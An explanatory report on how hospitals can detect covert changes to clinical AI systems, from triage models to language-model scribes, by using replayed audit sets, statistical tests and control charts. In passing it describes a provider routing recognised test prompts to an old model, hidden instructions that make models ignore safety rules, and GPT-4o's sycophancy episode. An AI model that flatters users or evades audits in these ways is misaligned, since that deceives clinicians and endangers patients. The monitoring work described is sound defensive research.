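Radiologists noticed that the tool was performing differently, and a team at their site ran both versions on the same 110 scans. Version 1.4 found stents in eight of the ten patients who had them, while version 1.3 had found none, so the vendor's claim about stents was true. But in patients without stents, the mean calcium score fell 36 percent, from 452.7 to 288.5. Eighteen patients moved from the moderate risk category to minimal, and another moved from severe to minimal.

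Carey's *Postdeployment monitoring needed for AI software updates* reports that radiologists favored the older version in 58.2 percent of cases and disagreed with both versions in six. This is weak evidence that the older scores were more accurate, since the radiologists were used to them and neither article reports an independent measurement of calcium. It is much better evidence that the scores fell because of a change in the software rather than in the patients.

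The vendor had announced the update, and nothing suggests that it wanted lower scores, but its marketing for the new version gave radiologists no reason to expect them. The hospital stopped relying on version 1.4 but could not automatically go back to 1.3. If it had kept an audit set, it could have found the drop in scores on the day of the update.

*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists, describes a similar case. After an update to a tool that measures lung nodules, an internal audit compared the old and new versions on the same scans. The versions disagreed about the number of nodules in 80 percent of cases. In about 20 percent of patients, the measured size differed enough to change follow-up.

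### Building the audit set

The cases should be the hospital's own, because the results of a vendor's tests elsewhere may not hold there. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained models to detect collapsed lungs using X-rays from one US hospital, then retrained them on 5,000 X-rays from another. The AUC rose by an average of 0.075 at the second hospital but fell by 0.176 at the first.

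The hospital starts with a random sample of recent arrivals that covers nights, weekends and different seasons. Random selection lets it estimate what share of ordinary patients a change affects. With a set chosen another way, the hospital can still detect a change but can't estimate its size in daily use. For *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (2025), Codlin, Vo and colleagues selected 2,708 of the 30,135 people X-rayed by a tuberculosis screening programme in Ho Chi Minh City. They included only people who had also had a laboratory test, usually because a radiologist found the X-ray suspicious. They acknowledge that their library has too few normal X-rays for choosing a threshold.

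Next, the hospital removes details that identify patients. Codlin and colleagues wrote a program that stripped names, birth years, sex, dates and site names from the X-ray files. Cases for a triage model need more care, because the model uses age and sex, and a nurse's typed note of the main complaint may name a relative. The hospital can replace names and record numbers, shift all the dates in a case by the same interval, and check that the cleaned case gets the same score as the original.

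Two clinicians who cannot see the model's output should then independently judge how urgent each case was, with a third settling disagreements. The hospital needs these judgements to tell whether patients who lost their urgent flag should have kept it, but not to detect a change. The Royal College of Radiologists advises that an audit meant only to find change over time may not need a full expert ruling on every case, provided it uses the same method throughout.

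The hospital supplements the random sample with many cases that score close to the threshold, for reasons explained below. It should label the two groups separately, because mixing them would lead it to overestimate how many ordinary patients a change affects.

The hospital should store each input exactly as the system received it, including blank fields, units and spelling mistakes. Rebuilding a case later from the medical record is risky because staff correct records. A blood pressure that was missing at triage may have been entered an hour afterwards. In *Training the diagnostic artificial intelligence in thyroid sonography*, researchers reran saved ultrasound scans from 110 patients after a vendor's update, and the software analysed 194 nodules where it had previously analysed 176. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* warns that updates to imaging systems sometimes cannot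 be reversed. A hospital that hasn't kept its inputs may therefore be unable to recreate them.

The hospital should run the whole set twice when it accepts the system from the vendor, recording every score, level and flag, along with the date, version name and known settings. If the two runs differ, either the model's answers vary for the same input or something in the input, such as a time stamp, changed between runs.

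After that, the hospital replays the set on a schedule and after every update. For AI in radiation oncology, *Integrating natural language processing into radiation oncology* recommends periodic tests on a stable reference dataset, with further tests after downtime or a change of computer hardware. A hospital worried about covert changes can't rely on update notices to decide when to test. With monthly replays, a change could go unnoticed for up to a month, so automated weekly or nightly replays are better if the vendor permits them.

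### How many cases it takes to notice a change

A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input and settings, so when a hospital replays its cases, even one different output shows that something has changed. The change may be harmless. New hardware can alter a score in the sixth decimal place, for example, so the hospital should decide beforehand how large a difference counts. It should also check its log of what it sent, in case its own interface altered the message. Language models can answer the same input in different ways, so they need repeated sampling.

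The audit set will miss a change if it contains none of the affected cases. Suppose that a change affects a share q of the hospital's patients. A randomly chosen case has a probability of 1 − q of being unaffected, so the probability that n random cases all miss the change is:

P(miss) = (1 − q)ⁿ

If a change affects 1 percent of patients, a set of 300 random cases has about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of including no affected patient and so missing the change. In general, a 95 percent chance of catching a change that affects a fraction q of patients requires about 3/q random cases. That is about 60 cases for a change affecting one patient in 20, and about 3,000 for a change affecting one in 1,000.

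In the earlier hypothetical hospital, the vendor raised the threshold and 50 of 1,000 weekly patients, or 5 percent, lost their urgent flag. A set of 300 random cases would almost certainly include some like these. But only five of the 50 patients, or 0.5 percent of all patients, needed urgent care. The probability that the set includes no case like these five is 0.995³⁰⁰, or 22 percent. In that case, the hospital would know that the model had changed but see no example of the harm, and might wrongly conclude that the change was safe.

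Adding cases near the threshold makes the set much more sensitive. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and the vendor moves the threshold from 60 to 62. This affects only patients who score between 60 and 62, who might make up 1 percent of arrivals. If the hospital instead picks cases spread evenly between 55 and 65, one in five will fall in the affected band. The chance that twenty such cases all miss the change is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent, which is lower than the chance with 300 random cases. If the set includes many cases in this range that clinicians have labelled urgent, it is also more likely to show who is harmed.

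A hospital that sees only labels, not scores, can still find the threshold. It can take a stored case, raise the heart rate one beat at a time until the label changes, and keep the versions just before and after the change. A five-level triage tool has several thresholds, and each needs its own cases.

A case that is borderline at one hospital may not be borderline at another. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Each of the four US health systems in the study had adjusted the model to its own patients. The score threshold needed to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another.

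### Which way the outputs moved

Once a replay reveals a change, the hospital can test whether the change is consistently in one direction. Suppose the hospital replays 500 random cases and the number of urgent flags falls from 75 to 50.

| | Flagged now | Not flagged now |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged at baseline | 50 | 25 |
| Not flagged at baseline | 0 | 425 |

McNemar's test uses only the cases whose flag changed. Here b = 25 cases lost their flag and c = 0 gained one. If the change had no overall direction, each of the 25 would have been equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of all 25 going the same way is 2 × (½)²⁵, or about 1 in 17 million. A common approximation for larger numbers is:

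χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

This gives 25 for the table, far above 3.84, which chance alone would exceed about one time in 20. An analyst who ignored the pairing and compared 75 flags among 500 patients with 50 among another 500 would find much weaker evidence of a change, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 60.

If the model is deterministic, the 25 changed flags already prove that something changed. The test adds evidence that the change removes more flags than it adds among patients outside the audit set as well. It doesn't show whether the patients who lost a flag were better off without it, or who gained from the change.

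*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports real paired data. The researchers ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a commercial program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, on the same 117,709 examinations from Norway. Of the 737 cancers that screening had detected, 58 received the top score only from the new version and 11 only from the old one. McNemar's formula gives 32, so the new version clearly gave more of these cancers the top score.

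The result was different for the 200 cancers diagnosed later, after screening had missed them. Version 1.7 gave 90 of them the top score and version 2.1 gave it to 89. Between versions, 23 cancers rose to the top score and 24 fell from it, together nearly a quarter of the cases. Someone comparing only the totals would have missed these changes.

A model can change while its accuracy stays the same. Taib, James and colleagues (2025) ran two versions of a mammography program on 600 cases from the test sets used to assess British screening staff. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography*, a summary of the study, reports an AUC of 0.93 for the older version and 0.94 for the newer, with no significant difference. The similar AUCs are reassuring about the program's overall quality, but they don't show how many individual readings changed.

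A software update can also have a large effect when the threshold stays the same. Codlin and colleagues compared versions 3.1 and 3.9 of a program that scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. The newer version had a slightly higher AUC (0.78 against 0.76), but its scores were generally higher too, with the median rising from 0.35 to 0.61. With the cut-off left at 0.217, the newer version would have sent 36.4 percent more people for laboratory tests. It would have found 17 more people with tuberculosis and raised 553 more false alarms. Raising the cut-off to 0.480 returned sensitivity to its old level and removed most of the extra tests.

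An auditor who checked only that the cut-off was still 0.217 would have missed all of this, so it is worth recording scores as well as flags. Whether the extra tests are worthwhile depends on how many the laboratory can handle and how much harm a missed case does. Updates often involve this trade-off. In *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, a later prototype of a brain haemorrhage detector found 11 more haemorrhages than an earlier one on the same 996 scans, but also raised 22 more false alarms.

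### Test copies and live records

The hospital may be able to replay cases only in a test copy of the system, not in the live one that staff use. The test copy could use default settings while the live system uses the hospital's own, or the vendor could update one before the other. A replay that found no change would then be weak evidence about the system that is ranking patients. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, from the UK medicines and devices regulator (MHRA), adds that changes in data inputs or in connections to other systems can affect results even if the product is unchanged.

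The hospital can check the test copy by sending it the stored inputs of a few dozen patients whom the live system scored the day before. If the scores match, the two are probably running the same model with the same settings. If they don't, either the systems differ or the hospital failed to capture the inputs properly. Repeating this check with each replay also catches later changes made only to the live system.

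Placing invented patients directly in the live record system is risky. A fictitious patient with chest pain could appear on the department's tracking board, take a nurse away from a real patient, or trigger orders and bills. Staff could mistake the record for a real patient's, and the visit could distort the hospital's statistics. It is safer to send cases to the live model through a connection that returns the score but writes nothing to the record.

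Hospitals already run models without showing clinicians the output. In the sepsis study, Wong and colleagues had the old version score patients silently while the new one triggered the alerts. This let them compare the two versions on the same 227,091 hospital encounters without an audit set, and the new version performed better at all four systems. But this method works only while the old version is still running, and a vendor making a covert change is unlikely to keep the old version available.

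### Ageing cases and leaks

An audit set gradually becomes less useful. If the model calculates age from a date of birth and today's date, every patient in the set grows older, and some scores will change even though the model has not. Shifting the dates before each replay prevents this by keeping every patient the same age. The mix of real patients also changes. A set collected before a new clinic opened won't reveal a change to the model that affects only that clinic's patients.

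Participants in the MHRA's workshop agreed that fixed benchmark sets may need updating, but noted that an update could alter the agreed reference point. If a hospital replaces all its cases after an undetected change to the model, the altered outputs become the new baseline. The hospital can reduce this risk by replaying the old set first, adding new cases only if the results match, and replacing perhaps a quarter of the set each year.

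Cases can also leak to the vendor, which could then train the model on them or, in principle, make the model return its old answers to them. When the vendor runs the model on its own computers, it receives the cases in every replay. Codlin and colleagues sent their X-rays to the software's maker, Lunit, which processed them with both versions and returned the scores. There is no sign that Lunit misused the X-rays, but they were no longer secret. In the thyroid study, the vendor had trained the update partly on "the Mainz data", which seem to be the study's own scans. If so, the program's better results on those patients may be partly due to training on their scans.

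A contract can forbid the vendor from training on test cases, though the hospital would struggle to verify compliance. The hospital can also limit how often it reuses each case. For example, it could record baseline scores for 3,600 cases at acceptance, then replay a different 300 each month for a year, so each case would reach the vendor only twice.

People sometimes perform differently when they know they are being tested. The summary of Taib and colleagues' study describes a "laboratory effect", in which staff reading test sets rich in cancers may recall more patients than usual. A system may also treat test cases differently if it can recognise them.

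The best precaution is to use unpublished, regularly refreshed cases that resemble ordinary ones. They should arrive one at a time at plausible hours, with a normal mix of complaints and realistic record numbers, because 300 borderline patients at three in the morning would be easy to recognize as a test. The hospital shouldn't disguise a repeated case by altering its vital signs, since even a small change could affect the score. Conditions outside the case matter too. For example, detecting a setting that takes effect only when the department is crowded requires paired cases with different levels of crowding.

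## Testing whether a language model behind an interface has changed

A hospital that replays stored cases to a deterministic triage model needs only one different score to know that something has changed. AI scribes and chat-based triage tools are harder to test. If a hospital plays the same recorded consultation to a scribe twice, it may get two differently worded notes even if the system hasn't changed. The tester therefore has to show that the new notes differ from the old ones by more than the old ones differ from each other.

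### Why the same input gives different text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely token. At temperature zero it should always pick the most likely one, but the output can still vary. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the computed probabilities shift slightly with the hardware and with the other requests a server is handling.

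*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends running each case several times, keeping the temperature fixed, and sending every case in a fresh session so that earlier cases cannot influence later ones. A hospital that buys a finished AI scribe may be able to control only the number of runs.

The foundation model that a scribe runs on can change without the scribe vendor's knowledge. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek kept the model name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while using it for ten successive releases. A vendor whose software requested that name would have received each new model automatically. Six of the nine model providers they examined have contract terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way, so even the vendor may need permission to test.

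Statisticians treat detecting a change in the model as a two-sample problem. The hospital collects a batch of outputs when it accepts the system and another batch later, using the same inputs. It then tests the hypothesis that the first batch's distribution, P, is the same as the second's, Q. The significance level is the rate of false alarms the hospital will tolerate, often 5 percent. The test's power is its probability of detecting a real change of a given kind.

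### Comparing two batches of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave the problem this form. Their test needs only the text of the replies. In their main experiments they sent 25 prompts, each the opening of a Wikipedia passage, and collected about ten continuations of up to 50 tokens for each. They compared the batches with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

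MMD = average similarity(old, old) + average similarity(new, new) − 2 × average similarity(old, new)

The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they match. Suppose two old replies to the same prompt match at 30 positions on average, and so do two new ones. If an old and a new reply also match at about 30, the MMD is close to zero. If they match at 24, the MMD is 30 + 30 − (2 × 24) = 12.

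To judge whether 12 is large, the tester can run a permutation test. This means mixing the old and new replies together, splitting them at random into two batches, and recomputing the MMD, then repeating this perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a value at least as large as the original.

With 250 replies per batch, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked. It also detected light retraining more than half the time. Retraining a model on computer code changed its continuations of Wikipedia passages enough for the test to detect, so a hospital may be able to detect a change without guessing what the vendor altered.

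In summer 2024 the researchers audited 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses where software sends requests to a model. Each was supposed to serve one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes. Eleven gave replies that differed detectably from those of Meta's versions. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the same test on companies reselling access to models, warns that a pass covers only the samples tested and does not certify the service.

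### Comparing with a trusted copy

A provider that recognises test prompts could send them to the old model and everything else to the new one. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) made test prompts harder to recognise in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* by asking 100 ordinary user questions once each. The tester also runs a trusted copy of the model 100 times on each question. A score measures how unexpected each reply's words are given the trusted copy's predictions. The tester then uses this score to rank the service's reply among the copy's 100 replies, as a fraction r between 0 and 1.

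If the service runs the same model, these fractions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here n is the number of questions, and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest fraction. A large ω² suggests that the service runs something else.

The researchers simulated providers that sent anywhere from none to all of the requests to an altered model, and averaged the power over that range. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 for hidden instructions designed to make a model ignore its safety rules, 0.39 to 0.64 for models heavily compressed to 4 bits per number, and at most 0.13 for milder 8-bit compression. The result for hidden instructions is the most relevant to scribes, because a vendor can change a system prompt overnight. But those instructions were drastic, and one extra sentence about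 chronic conditions would probably be harder to detect.

The method also showed a weakness in comparing text position by position. One service left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character, and the MMD test rejected it every time. Once the researchers restored the space, the rejection rate fell to about 21 percent. However, the rank-based test needs a trusted copy of the model, so it works only for models whose weights are public or whose owner supplies a copy.

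### Tracking the probabilities

Some services return the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens along with the text. These log-probabilities carry much more information than the single token that the software happened to draw. Chauvin and colleagues send the one-letter prompt "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities. After ten or more repetitions in each period, they average the values for each token and compute:

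S = average over tokens of |old mean − new mean|

A permutation test then gives the p-value. The researchers tried the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. Its AUC, here the probability that a changed model gives a larger S than an unchanged one, was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the MMD test. Hourly checks with this method would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

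They also checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities, since only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on a large marketplace returned them.

### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes B3IT, a method that gets similar sensitivity from text alone. It uses prompts for which two candidates for the first token are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, an unchanged model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, and the same token then appears every time. To find such prompts, the tester sends many short random ones three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer.

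Suppose a tester finds five prompts for which the model's response is equally likely to start with either of two tokens. The tester first sends each prompt 50 times and sees both tokens for all five. Every day after that, the tester sends each prompt three times and raises an alarm if each of the five gets the same first token all three times.

If nothing has changed, the three replies to one prompt agree with probability 2 × (½)³ = ¼. Assuming the replies are independent, all five prompts do so with probability:

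(¼)⁵ = 1/1,024

If an update has broken all five ties, the alarm is certain to sound. If it has broken only four, whether the alarm sounds depends on the fifth prompt. The probability is ¼ each day, so the tester would wait four days on average.

B3IT uses the same numbers of prompts and replies, but averages a measure of how much the token frequencies have changed. In tests on nine open models it reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year. The researchers then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight shifts that lasted at least four days. The public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed that one of these shifts occurred when the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

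### Checking every day without false alarms

The tester in the example checks every day, so with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,024 per check, the probability of at least one false alarm over a year is 1 − (1,023/1,024)³⁶⁵, or about 30 percent. Less careful testing raises false alarms far more often. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a conventional test repeated after every observation at the 5 percent level raised false alarms in 67 percent of unchanged data streams from one dataset and 75 percent from another.

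E-values solve this problem. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) defines an e-value as a number that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if nothing has changed. It works like the payout on a one-dollar bet against "no change", at odds that give the gambler no advantage. The tester multiplies successive e-values together, which is like reinvesting the winnings, and raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm. If α is 5 percent, the threshold is 20. If nothing has changed, the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, however often the tester checks and whenever they stop.

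One standard way to turn a p-value into an e-value is e = 1/(2√p). Three checks with p-values of 0.25, 0.01 and 0.01 give e-values of 1, 5 and 5. Their product is 25, which is enough for an alarm. Any p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1, so a long period without a change shrinks the product and can delay detection of a later change.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a monitoring system on this principle. It sends a fixed set of prompts, 800 short requests in all, and converts the replies into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text. The test statistic is the energy distance, which compares distances between old and new embeddings with the distances inside each batch:

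E = 2 × average distance(old, new) − average distance(old, old) − average distance(new, new)

The system sums this over the prompts, gets a p-value from a permutation test, and adds the result to the evidence from earlier checks. The researchers made five kinds of change to models they hosted, including a new model version, different serving software and compression. The system detected four kinds at the next hourly check. A small cut in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect. Every check uses the same baseline until there is an alarm, so an unusual first batch could make all the later ones look suspicious.

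### GPT-4o and Grok

Two companies have publicly described changes that altered how their general-purpose models behaved. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

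OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Over the following weekend, usage data and user feedback showed the problem. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance, and it admits that its release notes gave too little detail about what had changed. The update therefore counts as a covert change, although nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted the model to flatter users. An AI scribe rewarded when clinicians leave its notes unedited could also learn to please its users without its developer intending it.

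xAI's chatbot Grok changed because of its instructions. On 14 May 2025, someone altered the system prompt of the version that replies to posts on the social network X. The new prompt directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted by IT-Online. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users noticed because Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI called the change unauthorised. Whoever made it had got around the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, and xAI promised to publish its system prompts from then on.

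In July 2025, an update to code separate from the language model brought old instructions back into use, and Grok posted antisemitic comments. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours. In a statement carried by Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI credited X's users with helping it identify the problem quickly.

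Users caught these changes within hours or days because millions of them saw the replies and the behaviour was bizarre. Subtler faults can go unnoticed for longer. Chauvin and colleagues point out in their B3IT paper that infrastructure bugs degraded the replies of Anthropic's Claude in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 percent of requests to one model. A scribe that added an extra diagnosis to one note in ten would be similarly hard to catch, since each doctor sees only a few of the notes.

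### Alarms from harmless changes

These tests detect changes of any kind, including harmless ones. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system raised an alarm about a model hosted by the company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Nearly every November check of one model on another host, DeepInfra, set off an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by the model's developer set off none.

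Asking the provider may not reveal whether the model has changed. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. Cryptographic proof of which model produced an output would remove the need to guess, but it requires the provider's cooperation.

Some newer tests are designed to ignore harmless variation. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by the limits of what they know. It detected all 155 model substitutions tested, with no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) describes a test that rarely reacts to a changed temperature setting, mild compression or an added system prompt.

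This tolerance is useful to a customer who fears receiving a cheaper model than the one they paid for, but it could mislead a hospital. Adding a system prompt is among the easiest ways to make a scribe list more billable conditions, and a test that treats such prompts as harmless may miss the change. *API-TAIL* (2026) likewise counts undocumented default prompts among the legitimate choices an audit should allow for. A hospital would do better with a sensitive test, even if it raises some false alarms, provided someone has time to investigate them.

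### From raw models to clinical products

The researchers validated all five methods mainly on raw models, which accept any text and return a reply directly. A scribe surrounds such a model with other parts, so a hospital needs to test the finished scribe. In the Grok case, for example, the May change affected the bot on X, and someone testing the underlying model through xAI's developer interface would probably have found nothing wrong.

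| Test | Access needed | New requests per check | Use on a finished scribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text of replies | 250 | Possible with repeated recordings |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text, plus a trusted copy | 100 | Only if the vendor supplies a copy of the product |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | 10 | Only if the vendor passes the probabilities on |
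| B3IT | Text at very low temperature | 15 | Unlikely, since the hospital can't send random tokens |
| Behavioural fingerprints | Text of replies | 800 | Possible, with far fewer and longer outputs |

A hospital could record 25 scripted consultations with actors and play each one to the scribe ten times at acceptance and ten times at every later check. If each recording lasts ten minutes and the scribe accepts only live audio, one round takes almost 42 hours of playback. Monthly checks are therefore more realistic than hourly ones, unless the vendor accepts uploaded files. The hospital should use a test account whose drafts nobody edits, because some scribes adapt to clinicians' corrections.

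Comparing the notes position by position would work badly, because one extra word near the top shifts everything after it. Comparing embeddings avoids that problem, but a single added diagnosis may barely change the embedding of a long note. The hospital can reduce the risk of missing it by embedding and comparing each section of the note separately, including the assessment and plan, where such a diagnosis would probably appear.

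A fixed script of patient answers soon stops making sense with a chat-based triage tool, because the tool may word its first question differently each time and its second question depends on the patient's answer. If the product allows it, the hospital can load the same partial conversation each time and compare only the next reply, for example whether the tool advises an ambulance or a visit to the family doctor. Otherwise, the hospital can put all the symptoms in the opening message and compare the first replies.

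## Monitoring live use for signs of a change

Monitoring a system in daily use shows how it handles real patients, including kinds of patient that stored cases and scripted consultations leave out. It requires only outputs that the hospital already receives. But patients, staff and seasons change along with the software, so a shift in live figures has more possible explanations than a changed answer to a stored case.

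### What a hospital can watch

| Signal | How soon it can move | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as age, vital signs and blank fields | Same day | Reflects patients and data entry, not the model |
| Scores and flag rates | Days to weeks | Moves with the patients as well as the model |
| Clinicians' overrides | Days to weeks | Falls if staff stop checking the output |
| Patient outcomes | Weeks to months | Rare events, which treatment also affects |

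Charting inputs is useful even though they contain no information about the model. If flags become less frequent while patients' ages, vital signs and complaints stay the same, the software is more likely to be the cause. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) point out in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* that a hospital can chart inputs even when outcomes take a long time to arrive.

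For scores, a hospital can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, list as a general-purpose choice. The test finds the value x at which the shares of old and new scores at or below x differ most:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, D, is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of scores. If 60 percent of last year's scores were 20 or lower and 72 percent of this month's are, D is at least 0.12. The test could detect that a vendor had scaled the scores down. It would not detect a change to the threshold for flagging patients, because the scores would stay the same, so the hospital also needs to chart how often the tool flags patients.

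A hospital learns most from overrides when it counts upgrades and downgrades separately. After a vendor raises the threshold, attentive nurses will upgrade more patients whom the model no longer flags. But nurses who trust the model may accept its lower ratings, in which case the override rate stays flat or even falls, as it would if the model had improved.

### Signs of a push for throughput

If a vendor retuned a triage model to move patients faster, waits would probably get shorter, so shorter waits are not evidence that the model's objective is unchanged. Waiting times and the number of patients who leave unseen can both change within days, but staffing, free beds and public holidays also affect them. Both figures would also improve after an honest upgrade.

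Staff sometimes move a waiting patient to a more urgent level than triage assigned, usually within hours. These upgrades are closer to direct evidence of harm. However, the count depends on staff reassessing waiting patients and recording the result, and they may do less of both when the department is crowded.

Counting patients who return within 72 hours takes three days, plus time to compile the data. The count includes planned visits and unrelated problems, but misses patients who went to another hospital or died at home. The worrying pattern is shorter waits combined with more late upgrades and returns.

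Breaking these figures down by triage level can mislead, because the change alters which patients are in each level. For example, level 2 might have 100 patients, 60 of whom need admission, and level 3 might have 400, 100 of whom do. If the vendor moves the 20 mildest level 2 patients, 8 of whom need admission, down to level 3, the admission rate rises from 60 to 65 percent at level 2 and from 25 to almost 26 percent at level 3, although the patients are the same. Grouping patients by complaint and vital signs on arrival avoids this problem.

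### Control charts

A control chart plots a number over time, with limits that mark its normal range. The standard kind, the Shewhart chart, usually sets the limits three standard deviations either side of the mean. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), by a team largely from the FDA, applies this family of methods to data drift.

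The hypothetical hospital sees 1,000 patients a week and flags 150 of them on average. If chance alone makes the weekly count vary, its standard deviation is:

σ = √(1,000 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 11.3

The limits are therefore about 116 and 184. When the vendor raises the threshold and the average falls to 100, the first week's count has about a 95 percent chance of landing below the lower limit. But if the average falls only to 140, it takes more than a year on average for a weekly count to fall below 116.

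The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart catches small changes sooner by adding up the shortfalls from week to week. To detect a fall, the hospital computes:

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + (μ − xᵢ)/σ − k)

Here xᵢ is this week's count, μ is the normal average of 150, and the sum starts at zero. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from accumulating in the sum. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a statistics textbook, recommends setting k to half the shift the user wants to detect, measured in standard deviations. The hospital raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit, h.

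With k = 0.5, the sum grows only in weeks with at least six fewer flags than usual. If every week had exactly 140 flags, it would grow by 10/11.3 − 0.5, or 0.39, a week and pass h = 4 in the eleventh week. Real counts vary around 140, so the delay varies too. According to SAS, a statistical software company, these settings produce a false alarm every 335 weeks (about six and a half years) on average when nothing has changed. On average, they take 13.3 weeks to detect a fall of 0.75 standard deviations and 8.4 weeks to detect a fall of one standard deviation.

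The fall to 140 is 0.89 standard deviations, so the CUSUM takes about ten weeks on average to detect it. By then about 100 patients have lost their urgent flag. A Shewhart chart with a single lower limit and the same false alarm rate would take about 32 weeks. Lowering h to 3 would shorten the CUSUM's delay to between seven and eight weeks, but would cause a false alarm every 118 weeks.

The simpler Shewhart chart detects sudden large changes slightly faster. After one week with 100 flags, the CUSUM is 3.9, just below its limit, while the count is already far outside the Shewhart limits. According to the textbook, users often run both charts together.

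These delays apply only if chance alone moves the weekly count. If holidays and flu raise the standard deviation to 20, the fall to 140 is only half a standard deviation, and the CUSUM takes about 27 weeks to detect it. Monitoring many figures also increases false alarms, and twenty independent charts with these settings would produce one about every 17 weeks. Dolin and colleagues recommend procedures that control false alarms across all the charts.

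### Why missed patients appear later

The same hospital could chart the number of patients who deteriorate instead of the number of flags. Suppose prompt care prevents deterioration in 40 percent of the urgent patients the model flags, and all the urgent patients it misses deteriorate. At the original threshold, the model flags 45 urgent patients a week and misses 5, so 32 deteriorate (27 flagged and 5 missed). At the higher threshold, it flags 40 and misses 10, so 34 deteriorate (24 flagged and 10 missed).

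A weekly count that averages 32 has a standard deviation of nearly 6, so two extra cases are only about a third of a standard deviation. The CUSUM with the same settings would take about 47 weeks to detect them, whereas the fall in flags showed within a week. Reviewers who read the records of all unflagged patients could count the misses directly and would probably notice the rise from 5 to 10 in about three weeks, but they would have to read some 900 records a week.

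Some outcomes also take time to happen. Feng and colleagues suggest tracking an earlier substitute, such as survival at five days for a model that predicts survival at 30 days. This shortens the wait for each patient's result but doesn't reduce the number of patients needed.

### Adjusting for the mix of patients

An alarm shows that the figures have shifted, but the vendor may not have caused the shift. Rotalinti and colleagues warn that different kinds of drift can produce similar drops in performance. The Covid-19 pandemic changed the pattern of sepsis alerts so much that one hospital temporarily switched them off, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*.

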